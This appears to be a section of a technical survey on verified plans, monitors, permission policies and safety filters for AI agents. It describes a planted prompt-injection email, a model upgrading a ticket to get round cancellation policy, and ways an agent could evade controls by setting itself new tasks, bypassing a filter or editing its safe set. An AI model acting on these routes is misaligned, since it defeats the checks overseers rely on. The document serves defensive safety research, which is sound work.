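The setup happens once for each domain, such as an airline's customer service. A tool contract consists of a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. A payment tool, for example, might require a positive amount and return a confirmation number. A policy specification is a logical formula about the trace, the record of all calls so far with their inputs and results. The rule that an agent must check for flown flights before it cancels a reservation becomes:

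∀ cancellation c ∃ flown-flight check c′: c′ came before c, concerned the same reservation, and confirmed that no flight had been flown

Other formulas track where a value came from, so that a refund amount has to come from a reservation the agent looked up.

A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the policy document and the tools' documentation. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas in all.

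For each task, a model writes a plan as a graph. The nodes are stages of the procedure, the arrows are tool calls, and a condition on each arrow determines when the agent may follow it. Each standard procedure, such as cancelling, becomes a sub-plan with its own contract, and a larger plan can call it like a tool. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed the check when the planner could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

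Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, then checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. It works forwards through the graph, tracking what must be true at each stage given the earlier postconditions and branches. It must prove that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys every formula. The proof covers every result the contracts allow, much as the car's proof covers every disturbance within its bounds. If the check fails, the planner receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes in full, Soteria uses the one that came closest.

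The agent may still depart from its plan, so before each call runs, a monitor adds it to the trace and blocks it if any formula would then be false. After the call, the monitor compares the result with the postcondition and aborts the task if they disagree, because the contract must be wrong. When the task ends, the monitor checks for required follow-up steps, such as reading a file back after writing it.

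### One cancellation

For example, an agent may receive the request "Cancel reservation RES123" under a simplified policy that allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if no flight has been flown. The planner's first plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if it was booked no more than 24 hours ago. Dafny rejects this plan because it can cancel the reservation without checking whether any flight has been flown. The corrected plan makes that check immediately after the lookup.

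During execution, the model looks up the reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. Soteria blocks the call and returns the reason. The model then runs the check, which finds no flown flights, and the booking is 12 hours old, so the cancellation goes through.

Soteria can enforce a plan in strict or guided mode. Strict mode permits only the calls the plan lists for the current stage. Guided mode shows the agent the remaining steps but permits any call that breaks no formula. If the customer also asks about reservation RES456 halfway through, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though it is harmless, and guided mode allows it.

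### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with many tool calls. The table shows the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. The last three columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a formula.

| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Within the rules, no guardrail | Within the rules, best other guardrail | Within the rules, Soteria |
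|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

With Soteria, no model broke a formula in any task. Without it, at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark were free of violations. But Soteria's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The score shows that the enforcement works, but it is weak evidence that the formulas capture the policy.

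The completion rates are more informative, since the benchmarks score them separately. Without a plan, Opus often gathered everything it needed for a retail task and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. A plan that states which change to make, and when, seems to have fixed this.

Soteria's gains varied. On Toolathlon, following the rules reduced the number of tasks Opus completed to below its total without any guardrail. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best rival 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

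On the airline tasks, adding the static check to an unverified plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor brought both to zero. A proof about a plan does not cover actions the agent takes outside it, so the guarantee depends on the monitor. The plan mainly helps the agent finish its tasks.

### The proof is only as good as the draft

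Both the static check and the monitor rely on the contracts and formulas being correct. If the model's draft misstates a rule and the reviewers miss it, Soteria will enforce the wrong rule exactly as written. If the draft omits a rule, the hazard it should have covered is left unrestricted, as happens when a safe set forbids too little.

In one unguarded run, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one of them to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled both. According to He and colleagues, the upgrade was a workaround that the policy does not permit, though the benchmark gave the run full credit. Soteria's monitor would have required a check for flights already flown before the cancellation. But its eligibility formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class or another valid reason, so an agent that upgraded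 the ticket, looked it up again and ran the flight check could apparently still cancel it.

The formula for flown flights has another gap, which matters more for an outer loop. It accepts any earlier check on the same reservation, however old. This is harmless in a short conversation, but if the trace carried over from task to task, a check made before the first flight would still count after the passenger had flown. Someone must therefore decide which records have to persist between tasks, such as that of a deleted file, and which have to expire, such as that of a flown-flight check.

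The formulas also describe the airline's rules but not the customer's wishes, so a plan could satisfy every formula even if the planner misread the request and chose the wrong one of the customer's reservations.

### A new permission policy for each task

A few hours of human review is reasonable for an airline that handles thousands of similar requests, but a personal agent may get a new kind of task every few minutes. In some systems, a model therefore writes a new policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it.

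*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system whose policy model reads the user's request and a limited set of trusted facts, such as the user's name and email addresses, but never the contents of emails or files. For the request "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the policy allows the agent to send email only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting any email. Each rule comes with a written reason, and the developer can ask the user to approve the policy before the task starts.

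The isolation protects Conseca against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email with instructions to forward security reports to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, which was to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. On average, the agent completed 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. A fixed policy that forbade all changes also blocked the forwarding, but the agent could not complete any task under it.

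Because of this isolation, the policy cannot adapt. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's latest email says, the policy model has to predict which permissions the agent will need. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it can allow a thousand emails if each one is harmless by itself.

Progent, the system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, lets the policy change during the task. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a new one after each tool result. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then tests whether

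A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it only narrows the old one. Otherwise the new policy is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list in an email, and the list says to post a summary on the messaging service Slack. Permission to post is an expansion. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, limiting posts to that name is a narrowing. If a later email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger and misleads the policy model, the model can still only propose another expansion, which needs approval.

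Depending on the setting, a person or a list of rules for particular tools decides whether to approve expansions, or Progent automatically approves or rejects all of them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had set it to approve every expansion, as a worst case, so this result doesn't depend on the solver. The first policy alone reduced the share to 2.5%, and a human reviewer brought it to zero. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so a careful user would not have to answer many questions. When approval is automatic, nothing prevents Progent's updates from relaxing the constraints when a tool result contains an attacker's instructions, a risk that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns about.

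Narrowing a policy is not always harmless either. If an update removes an agent's permission to deposit money while a transfer is half finished, the update passes the solver's test even though the current state is not safe under the new policy.

| | Soteria | Conseca | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A model and human reviewers, once per domain | A model, for each task | A model, for each task |
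| On what evidence | Policy documents and tool descriptions | The request and trusted facts | The request, and later the tool results |
| Who may widen it during a task | Nobody | Nobody | A person or an automatic setting |
| Who may widen it for the next task | The human reviewers | The model | The model, within any fixed limits |

The last row matters most for an outer loop. Progent's guarantee covers only changes to an existing policy, and each new task starts with a new policy, which the solver does not check against any other. Progent and Conseca both treat the request as trusted, on the assumption that it comes from a well-meaning user. If the outer loop writes the requests, an agent that cannot get permission to send email in one task could get it by setting itself another task that involves sending email.

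Information from one task can also leak into the policy for the next. Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted, so if the agent saved an attachment under a name that an attacker chose, the policy model would read that name before the next task. Conseca's optional user approval would help. Progent also supports handwritten generic policies, which no task policy can override.

### Training a planner to respect limits

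Training a model to write safe plans would avoid many rejections. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeGen-LLM* for four kinds of planning problem: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects between rooms and tightening nuts. Each had its own safety constraints, such as never overloading the ferry.

The models first learned to imitate plans that a validator program had accepted. They then wrote several plans for each new problem, and the validator graded them. From lowest to highest, the five grades were for plans that were unreadable, broke a safety constraint, attempted an impossible action, missed the goal, or succeeded. Within the middle three grades, a plan scored higher the further it got.

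Fan and colleagues tested the models on 50 unseen problems of each kind. After training, Qwen3-14B solved 88% to 100% of the problems, depending on the kind, and 0% to 2% of its plans broke a safety constraint. The smaller Llama-8B solved 78% to 94%, and 0% to 4% of its plans broke a constraint. Before training, neither model solved more than 2% of the problems of any kind.

These improvements are large, but they do not guarantee safety. Even with no violations in 50 problems, the true violation rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The test problems also came from the same four domains as the training problems. Qwen's average violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4.0% when the problems were written in ordinary language instead of a formal planning language. A verifier can reject an unsafe plan however the problem is worded, provided the formal constraint is correct.

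A model can also have a low violation rate without taking the constraints into account, because many constraints don't affect the plan it would have written anyway. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, kept only problems where the constraint ruled out an otherwise valid plan. Among the plans that reached the goal, 80% broke the constraint when the model had trained on problems without constraints, compared with 0.8% when it had trained on the selected problems.

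Training works well together with a verifier. When Xu and colleagues had a verifier return rejected plans for revision, the fully trained Llama-8B needed an average of 1.5 attempts per problem, counting the first, while the untrained model used nearly all three allowed attempts and almost never succeeded. On a real robot arm, the verifier accepted plans for 19 of 30 block-stacking trials, and the arm completed 14 of those 19. In the other five, it placed a block inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. The verification relied on the assumption that a block ends up where the plan puts it, which is the same kind of error as a wrong tool contract.

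### Gates that judge an endless series of changes

A gate with a small error rate may be good enough for one task, but an outer loop keeps submitting new ones. Scrivens studies the corresponding problem for a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. At step n, the gate has two rates:

- δₙ is the probability that it accepts a change, given that the change is unsafe.
- TPRₙ, the true positive rate, is the probability that it accepts a change, given that the change is safe.

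Scrivens asks for two things at once:

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first condition limits total risk, as a lifetime risk budget does. The second requires the gate to keep accepting improvements indefinitely, because a gate that rejected everything would meet the first condition but be useless.

A statistical classifier can't usually meet both. It judges each change by some measured features, and safe and unsafe changes can have similar features. To accept fewer unsafe changes, it has to accept a smaller range of feature values, and this also excludes safe changes. Suppose the gate sees a single score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier then has these rates:

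| Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% |

The general proof starts from the ratio between how common a feature value is among safe changes and how common it is among unsafe ones. Averaging this ratio over the unsafe changes, and counting only the accepted values, gives TPRₙ. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, then splits this average into two factors:

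TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

The constant C depends only on how different the two groups are. If the permitted risk follows a power law, δₙ = c/n^p with p > 1, then the sum of the true positive rates is at most C · c^β · Σ 1/n^(pβ), which is finite if pβ > 1. Scrivens shows that such a β exists if the two groups are not too different. For the bell curves and p = 2, β = 2/3 and C = e work, so the terms shrink like 1/n^(4/3) and their sum is finite. The gate therefore accepts only finitely many improvements with probability 1.

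The schedule ε/(n(n + 1)), which keeps lifetime risk within a budget, behaves like a power law with p = 2. With a budget of 0.10 and the bell curves above, the best classifier would accept about one safe change on average over its lifetime, even if every proposal were safe.

Schedules that decay more slowly than any such power law, such as c/(n ln² n), are an exception. Their sum is still finite, but the upper bounds on the true positive rates no longer add up to a finite number, so the best classifier may in principle meet both conditions. This helps little in practice, because Scrivens also proves a limit for any finite number of steps that holds for every schedule. With the same bell curves and a total risk of 1 spread over a million steps, a classifier accepts at most about 87 safe changes, while a verifier that accepted half of all safe changes would accept 500,000.

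### How a verifier escapes

A sound verifier accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe, so δₙ is zero at every step and risk does not accumulate. Scrivens's example starts with a controller already proved safe in a fixed list of scenarios, with a margin m to the nearest obstacle. If the system's path shifts by at most L per unit of change in the parameters, the verifier accepts any new parameters within a distance m/L of the original ones.

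Suppose a controller always stops the car at 90 m, 10 m before the line, and a unit change in its parameters shifts the car's path by at most 50 m. The gate accepts changes smaller than 10/50 = 0.2, because none of them can take the car over the line.

The theorem doesn't apply to the verifier, even though the verifier is also a rule that accepts some changes and rejects others. The theorem assumes that unsafe changes occur wherever safe ones do, but the region around the original parameters contains no unsafe changes. For the theorem not to apply, the gate must be able to identify such a region, and a classifier that looks only at a few overlapping features can't.

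In a test with a 240-parameter controller, all 200 sampled changes inside the region were safe, and the gate accepted 28.6% of safe changes. Scrivens also applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. All 50 sampled changes inside the region were safe, and the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes. "Safe" here meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, did not double. Scrivens estimated L from random samples and multiplied it by five, so the guarantee holds only if the result is high enough. Proven bounds were available for systems with up to 17,408 parameters.

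The gate can accept infinitely many changes, but all of them stay close to the original parameters. To improve further, the system needs a new starting point, and someone has to prove that one safe too.

### From parameter changes to task changes

Scrivens's theorems are about continuous parameters, which tasks written in words are not, but the inequality itself requires only two overlapping groups and a gate that sees their features. A gate that judges tasks from a short description would often be in this position. For example, "Tidy the directory" is safe if there is a backup and unsafe if there isn't, but the description is the same either way. The main theorem also assumes that the mix of proposals stays the same, though an extension allows it to change as long as safe and unsafe proposals never become too easy to tell apart. A language model that screens an endless series of self-chosen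 tasks would therefore probably face the same choice between growing risk and growing refusal. The limit does not apply if engineers have restricted the outer loop to a list of verified tasks, because then there are no unsafe proposals to confuse with safe ones.

The escape carries over less easily. The verifier's proof holds for a fixed list of scenarios, and Scrivens notes that changing this list requires a new validation. If the dispatcher moves the car's line from 100 m to 95 m, the margin halves and so does the permitted change in parameters. If the line moves to 80 m, the original controller is itself unsafe, so the gate has no safe controller to start from. Tasks also lack a useful measure of distance. "Delete the copies" and "delete the originals" differ by one word but have very different effects. A proof for one task therefore doesn't cover similar tasks, and each task needs its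 own proof, as in Soteria.

Such a proof makes δₙ zero only with respect to the written formulas. If the draft omits a rule and the system therefore accepts 1% of unsafe tasks, that rate stays at 1% at every step, and the sum of the δₙ grows without limit even though every proof is correct.

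## Keeping one safe set for every task

A third remedy needs no new proof when the goal changes. It splits the specification into a permanent part (the allowed set K, the environment model and the fallback) and a changeable part (the target and the horizon). The outer loop may set the changeable part freely, but a safety filter checks every action against the permanent part, whatever the task.

The dispatcher may therefore send the car any destination at any time. The filter runs the same check on every action, testing whether p + v²/8 will still be at most 100 afterwards.

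### Any sequence of goals

At each time step t, the outer loop sets a goal zₜ. These goals may contradict each other, and each may depend on everything that has happened so far. The planner proposes an action for zₜ, and the filter lets it through if every next state it could lead to lies in S(K). Otherwise, the filter substitutes an action that meets this condition.

The claim is that if the system starts in S(K), it never leaves K, whatever the goals are. The proof is by induction:

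- At the start, the state x₀ is in S(K) by assumption.
- Suppose xₜ is in S(K). Some policy then keeps the system in K for ever, whatever the disturbances. After that policy's first action, the rest of the policy still does so, which means that the next state is also in S(K). At least one action therefore passes the test. The filter executes an action that passes, and so xₜ₊₁ is in S(K).
- Every state is therefore in S(K), which lies inside K.

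The goal zₜ affects only what the planner proposes, and the second step holds for any proposal, even when the goals come from a hostile dispatcher that knows exactly how the filter works. Such a dispatcher can delay the car by ordering it to 150 m, then to 1,000 m, then to 150 m again, but can't make it cross the line.

The handover condition holds automatically because the safe set stays the same when the task changes. The filter has nothing to recompute, so a new goal causes no delay, and the outer loop can change goals at any rate. Like S(K), the tool-call certificate is valid for any controller, but it holds only up to its horizon, while S(K) has no time limit.

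*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves a version of this result for agents that learn by trial and error in a random environment. Such an agent keeps changing its policy, much as an outer loop keeps changing the goal. The theorem covers any sequence of policies that the learning algorithm produces. Engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of tasks, as long as the environment's dynamics and the set of failures stay the same.

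The outer loop may also choose between modes of operation. Borquez and colleagues prove that a filter can keep such a system in its safe set whatever policy it follows. Their filter first checks a proposed switch and replaces it if it leads out of the safe set, then checks the action in the new mode. They tested it on a simulated spacecraft that can fire its thrusters for 60 seconds and must then wait 300 seconds before firing them again. The original policy was to do nothing, and the filter fired the thrusters when the craft would otherwise have hit an obstacle. Each check took about 0.2 milliseconds because the safe set was computed in advance. Computing that set is much slower. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as usual, and also with the square of the number of modes.

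### What the proof still needs

The induction relies on the environment model to conclude that the next state lies in S(K). *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can go wrong at this step. Its filter guards a robot arm controlled by a model that takes camera images and a written instruction. The filter encloses the gripper and the most critical obstacle in separate ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. The theorem guarantees that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object.

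In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter raised the collision-free share from 17.1% to 68.9%. The theorem is correct, but its assumptions often failed, and nearly a third of episodes still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to choosing the wrong obstacle, errors in locating obstacles, and data cleaning that made them look smaller than they were. Other parts of the arm also hit things, since the filter covers only the gripper.

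The safe set must also be correct. Oh and colleagues compared two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside walls. One filter allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs of each task. The other filter relied on a learned value function and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two standard learning methods that had no filter.

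The second premise is that nothing can bypass the filter. The proof assumes that the system executes the filter's action, so the planner must have no other route to the brakes. This is harder to arrange for a software agent, because one that can run its own scripts may reach a service directly. One solution is to give the service's password only to the filter, so that calls from anything else fail.

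The third premise is that the outer loop can't edit the safe set. Each step of the induction must start and end in the same S(K), so the argument fails if the outer loop can replace K between steps. It also fails if the set can be edited indirectly. For example, an agent that can clear the record of a deleted file can change what the filter allows without changing the rules. The outer loop must therefore also have no control over the records the filter uses to work out the current state.

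### Invariant and transient goals

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) similarly divides goals into invariant and transient ones in a general design for autonomous agents. An invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, is a constraint that the agent must always respect and never completes. A transient goal, such as parking or charging the battery to 80%, is one the agent can set aside after reaching it. The agent needs both kinds, just as it needs both safety and liveness.

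In this design, the agent generates some of its own goals. For example, when a car's battery falls below 15%, one module lists options such as two charging stations and the home base, picks the best one the rules permit, and passes it on as a transient goal. An outer loop should set goals this way because the proof holds for any transient goal.

However, the design does not by itself protect the invariant goals. The agent stores them in the same knowledge base as everything else it knows, and its modules update that knowledge base as they run. A designer would have to make the invariant goals read-only.

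Some constraints that sound permanent don't belong in K. Sifakis also counts keeping performance above a threshold as an invariant goal. For the car, this could be a minimum speed of 5 m/s, which leaves no safe states when combined with the line. If the set is permanent, engineers can at least check for such conflicts once, before the system runs.

### Shields that accept new goals

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, describe a shield that enforces both safety and liveness and accepts new objectives while the system runs. The liveness objectives here are mostly of the form "keep coming back to this place". From each objective, a program computes a template that sorts some of the actions into three groups:

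- Unsafe actions, which the system must never take.
- Actions that it may take for a while but must eventually give up.
- Groups of actions that make progress. If the system keeps returning to states where such a group is available, it must keep taking an action from the group.

The shield adjusts the probabilities with which a planner randomly chooses actions. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For a progress group, it counts the visits on which the planner could have taken one of the group's actions but didn't. It then adds γ times this count to the probability of each action in the group and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

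Suppose the planner takes the useful action with probability 0.05 and another action with probability 0.95, and each missed chance adds γ = 0.1 to the useful action's weight. After five missed chances, the useful action has a weight of 0.55 out of a total of 1.5, so its probability is about 0.37. The shield also drops any action whose probability is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it drops the other action after 180 missed chances, leaving only the useful action.

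When a new objective arrives, the program combines the objective's template with the existing ones. The guarantee carries over if the system is then in the combined winning region, the set of states from which it can achieve all the objectives together. This is another handover condition, and it fails if the system is outside that region when the new objective arrives.

Anand and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting only liveness objectives at run time, so the safety part stays the same. They also assume that the robot can reach every new target from every safe state, which is common in robotics because most robots can retrace their path. Under this assumption, a new objective never shrinks the winning region.

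The car has no reverse gear, so it does not meet the assumption. If it is at 85 m and the dispatcher orders it to a bay between 70 m and 80 m, it can't obey, so liveness fails. But the order does not change which actions are unsafe, so a filter that keeps enforcing the safety part still stops the car at the line.

The experiments used 383 randomly generated grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. A robot had learned to collect as much reward as possible, and the shield had to make it keep visiting a certain region as well. Anand and colleagues compared the shield with a simple alternative that made the robot's choices more random, so that it sometimes wandered into the region. Over 100,000 steps per grid, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than the randomized one while collecting a similar reward. A higher γ led to more visits and less reward, especially when the region was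 far from the reward.

These tests mainly measured the effect of γ. Anand and colleagues demonstrated new objectives in an interface where a user can add targets and walls during a run. Unlike new targets, new walls change the safety part and can shrink the winning region.

### What a common limit costs

Suppose the dispatcher has three kinds of task, with the line at 100 m, 80 m and 60 m. A single permanent set that respects all three limits must use the strictest one. The table shows the highest safe speed under each limit.

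| Position | Line at 100 m | Line at 80 m | Line at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 28.3 m/s | 25.3 m/s | 21.9 m/s |
| 30 m | 23.7 m/s | 20.0 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 50 m | 20.0 m/s | 15.5 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 70 m | 15.5 m/s | 8.9 m/s | Not allowed |

At 50 m, the common limit cuts the permitted speed from 20 m/s to 8.9 m/s. Beyond 60 m, it rules out driving, so a delivery to 90 m becomes impossible even though it was safe under its own limit.

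A cleverer controller could not avoid this cost. Danielson, Bridgeman and Di Cairano (2018), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Constraint Satisfaction in Switched Systems*, study systems whose dynamics and limits may switch between modes without warning. They look for a set Cᵢ for each mode i with two properties:

- From any state in Cᵢ, the controller can keep the system in Cᵢ for as long as mode i lasts.
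- For every permitted switch from mode i to mode j, the controller can bring the system from Cᵢ into Cⱼ within the minimum time that mode j lasts, while obeying mode j's limits throughout.

An algorithm starts with all the states each mode allows and repeatedly removes those that lack either property. The remaining states form the largest collection of such sets. Danielson and colleagues prove that a controller can guarantee that the system stays within its limits under every permitted sequence of switches if and only if the system starts in these sets or can enter them before the current mode's minimum time runs out. If the sets are empty, no controller can guarantee this.

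If the dispatcher may switch the car between the three lines at any moment, all three safe sets shrink to the states with p + v²/8 ≤ 60. From any other state, the dispatcher could switch to the line at 60 m and the car would cross it. But if the dispatcher may only move the line outwards, each mode keeps its full safe set. Restricting which changes the outer loop may make can therefore remove far fewer states from the safe sets than preparing for every change.

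Danielson and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car that changes lanes. The limits of the two lanes don't overlap, so safety can't be guaranteed for a direct switch from one to the other. They added a transition mode that allows both lanes and lasts at least 2.4 seconds. With these sets, the controller kept the car within its limits, while a conventional controller that steered smoothly towards the centre of the lane did not. The possibility of switching also made the safe set for driving at 60 km/h smaller than the one for 80 km/h, because the planner might switch to the higher speed at any moment.

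A common safe set for every task can rule out almost everything a software agent could do. If the agent must not delete files in one task and must not send email in another, the common set forbids both in every task. With enough such limits, the agent can do nothing useful, as happened under the fixed policy in Tsai and Bagdasarian's tests.

#### The filter itself need not cost anything

All these losses come from the choice of K. Oh and colleagues prove that the filter adds no further loss in the long run, provided it is the least restrictive one for S(K) and the agent's learning method converges. An agent that learns with such a filter in place ends up performing as well as the best policy that never leaves the safe set. In their tests, the filtered agents matched or outperformed the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the agent with the simulation-based filter also learned faster, perhaps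 because it spent no time on attempts that ended in the wall.

An outer loop often sends goals to a planner that has never trained with the filter, so the arm in Hu and colleagues' tests may be a better guide. The filter raised its overall success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the arm stopped knocking over objects that then blocked its way. But success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle could move the arm into positions rare in its training data, such as unusually high ones, and that it failed to recover from them.

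### Harms that depend on the task

A permanent set works best for harms that are visible in the state, such as a car beyond a line. Some harms are harder to describe this way. In an example from *CSF*, a robot makes nearly the same movement to kick a ball as to kick a person, so limits on its joints and speed can't distinguish the two kicks. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls such dangers contextual hazards, because they depend on a wider situation that unfolds over time.

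Often the engineer can solve this by adding the missing fact to the state. If the state records whether a person is standing in front of the robot, K can exclude kicking in that case. Similarly, a running total of payments lets K exclude harm that builds up over several actions. The proof then works as before, provided the system can observe these facts reliably.

A single safe set fails when what is safe depends on the task. A robot arm has to touch a bowl to pick it up, but must avoid the bowl when fetching something else. Hu and colleagues warn that a simple filter may treat the bowl as an obstacle in both cases. Their system therefore uses a model to identify what to avoid from the instruction, so part of the safe set changes with the task. Similarly, deleting a file may be harmful only if nobody asked for it.

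The engineer could include the goal z in the state, but the outer loop can change z at any moment. The engineer then has to treat the goal as a disturbance in the proof and cover every value it might take. The result is the common set again, with the same drawback. A rule such as "never delete a file unless the task requires it" is no better if the outer loop writes the tasks, because it can set itself a task that requires the deletion.

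*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a permanent library of written safety rules but applies only some of them at a time. A small model selects the rules that suit the task and the scene, and a second model inspects the resulting plan. If the plan fails, the second model corrects the list of rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot calls a human. Approved corrections add new rules to the library and are used to retrain both models.

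This handles unexpected hazards better than a fixed list would, but it lacks the guarantee of a permanent set because either model can leave out any rule for the current task. Rules that must always hold should bypass the selection step.

### Adding limits inside the permanent set

An engineer does not have to choose between one strict set for everything and a new set for each task. The permanent set can contain only the limits that no task may ever break, and each task can add its own limits inside it. If K′ is the allowed set for a task, the rule is

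K′ ⊆ K

For the car, K would keep the line at 100 m, perhaps because of a wall behind it. A task could move the line in to 80 m or 60 m, but not out to 120 m. On a task with no extra limit, the car could still drive at 20 m/s at 50 m. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) combines limits in a similar way. Its robot starts with general guidelines, such as following pedestrians' social norms, and infers specific limits from camera images. The robot aims to stay within the intersection of all these limits with a chosen probability, so each added limit can only narrow the allowed set.

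The filter must be able to break the added limit while still enforcing the permanent one. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) does this with one hard constraint and one learned constraint, which includes a slack variable δ ≥ 0 for the amount by which the filter may break it. Since δ can be as large as necessary, the learned constraint never rules out an action that satisfies the hard one, and the induction for the hard constraint still holds unchanged.

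The same approach works for a task's limit. If the line moves to 80 m when the car is at 70 m and travelling at 10 m/s, the car cannot stop in time, but full braking keeps δ to 2.5 m, the smallest possible. If the filter treated both limits as hard, it would have no permitted action.

The proof for arbitrary goal sequences covers only the permanent set, K. The limits at 80 m and 60 m still need the handover check, and they may be relaxed if they arrive too late. If a breach at 60 m would be as serious as one at 100 m, the 60 m limit belongs in K, where it will restrict every task.

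The outer loop can also drop an added limit when it starts the next task. This is harmless if the loop set the limit itself. But if a person asked the car to stay behind 80 m all day, the limit needs the same protection as K until the day ends.
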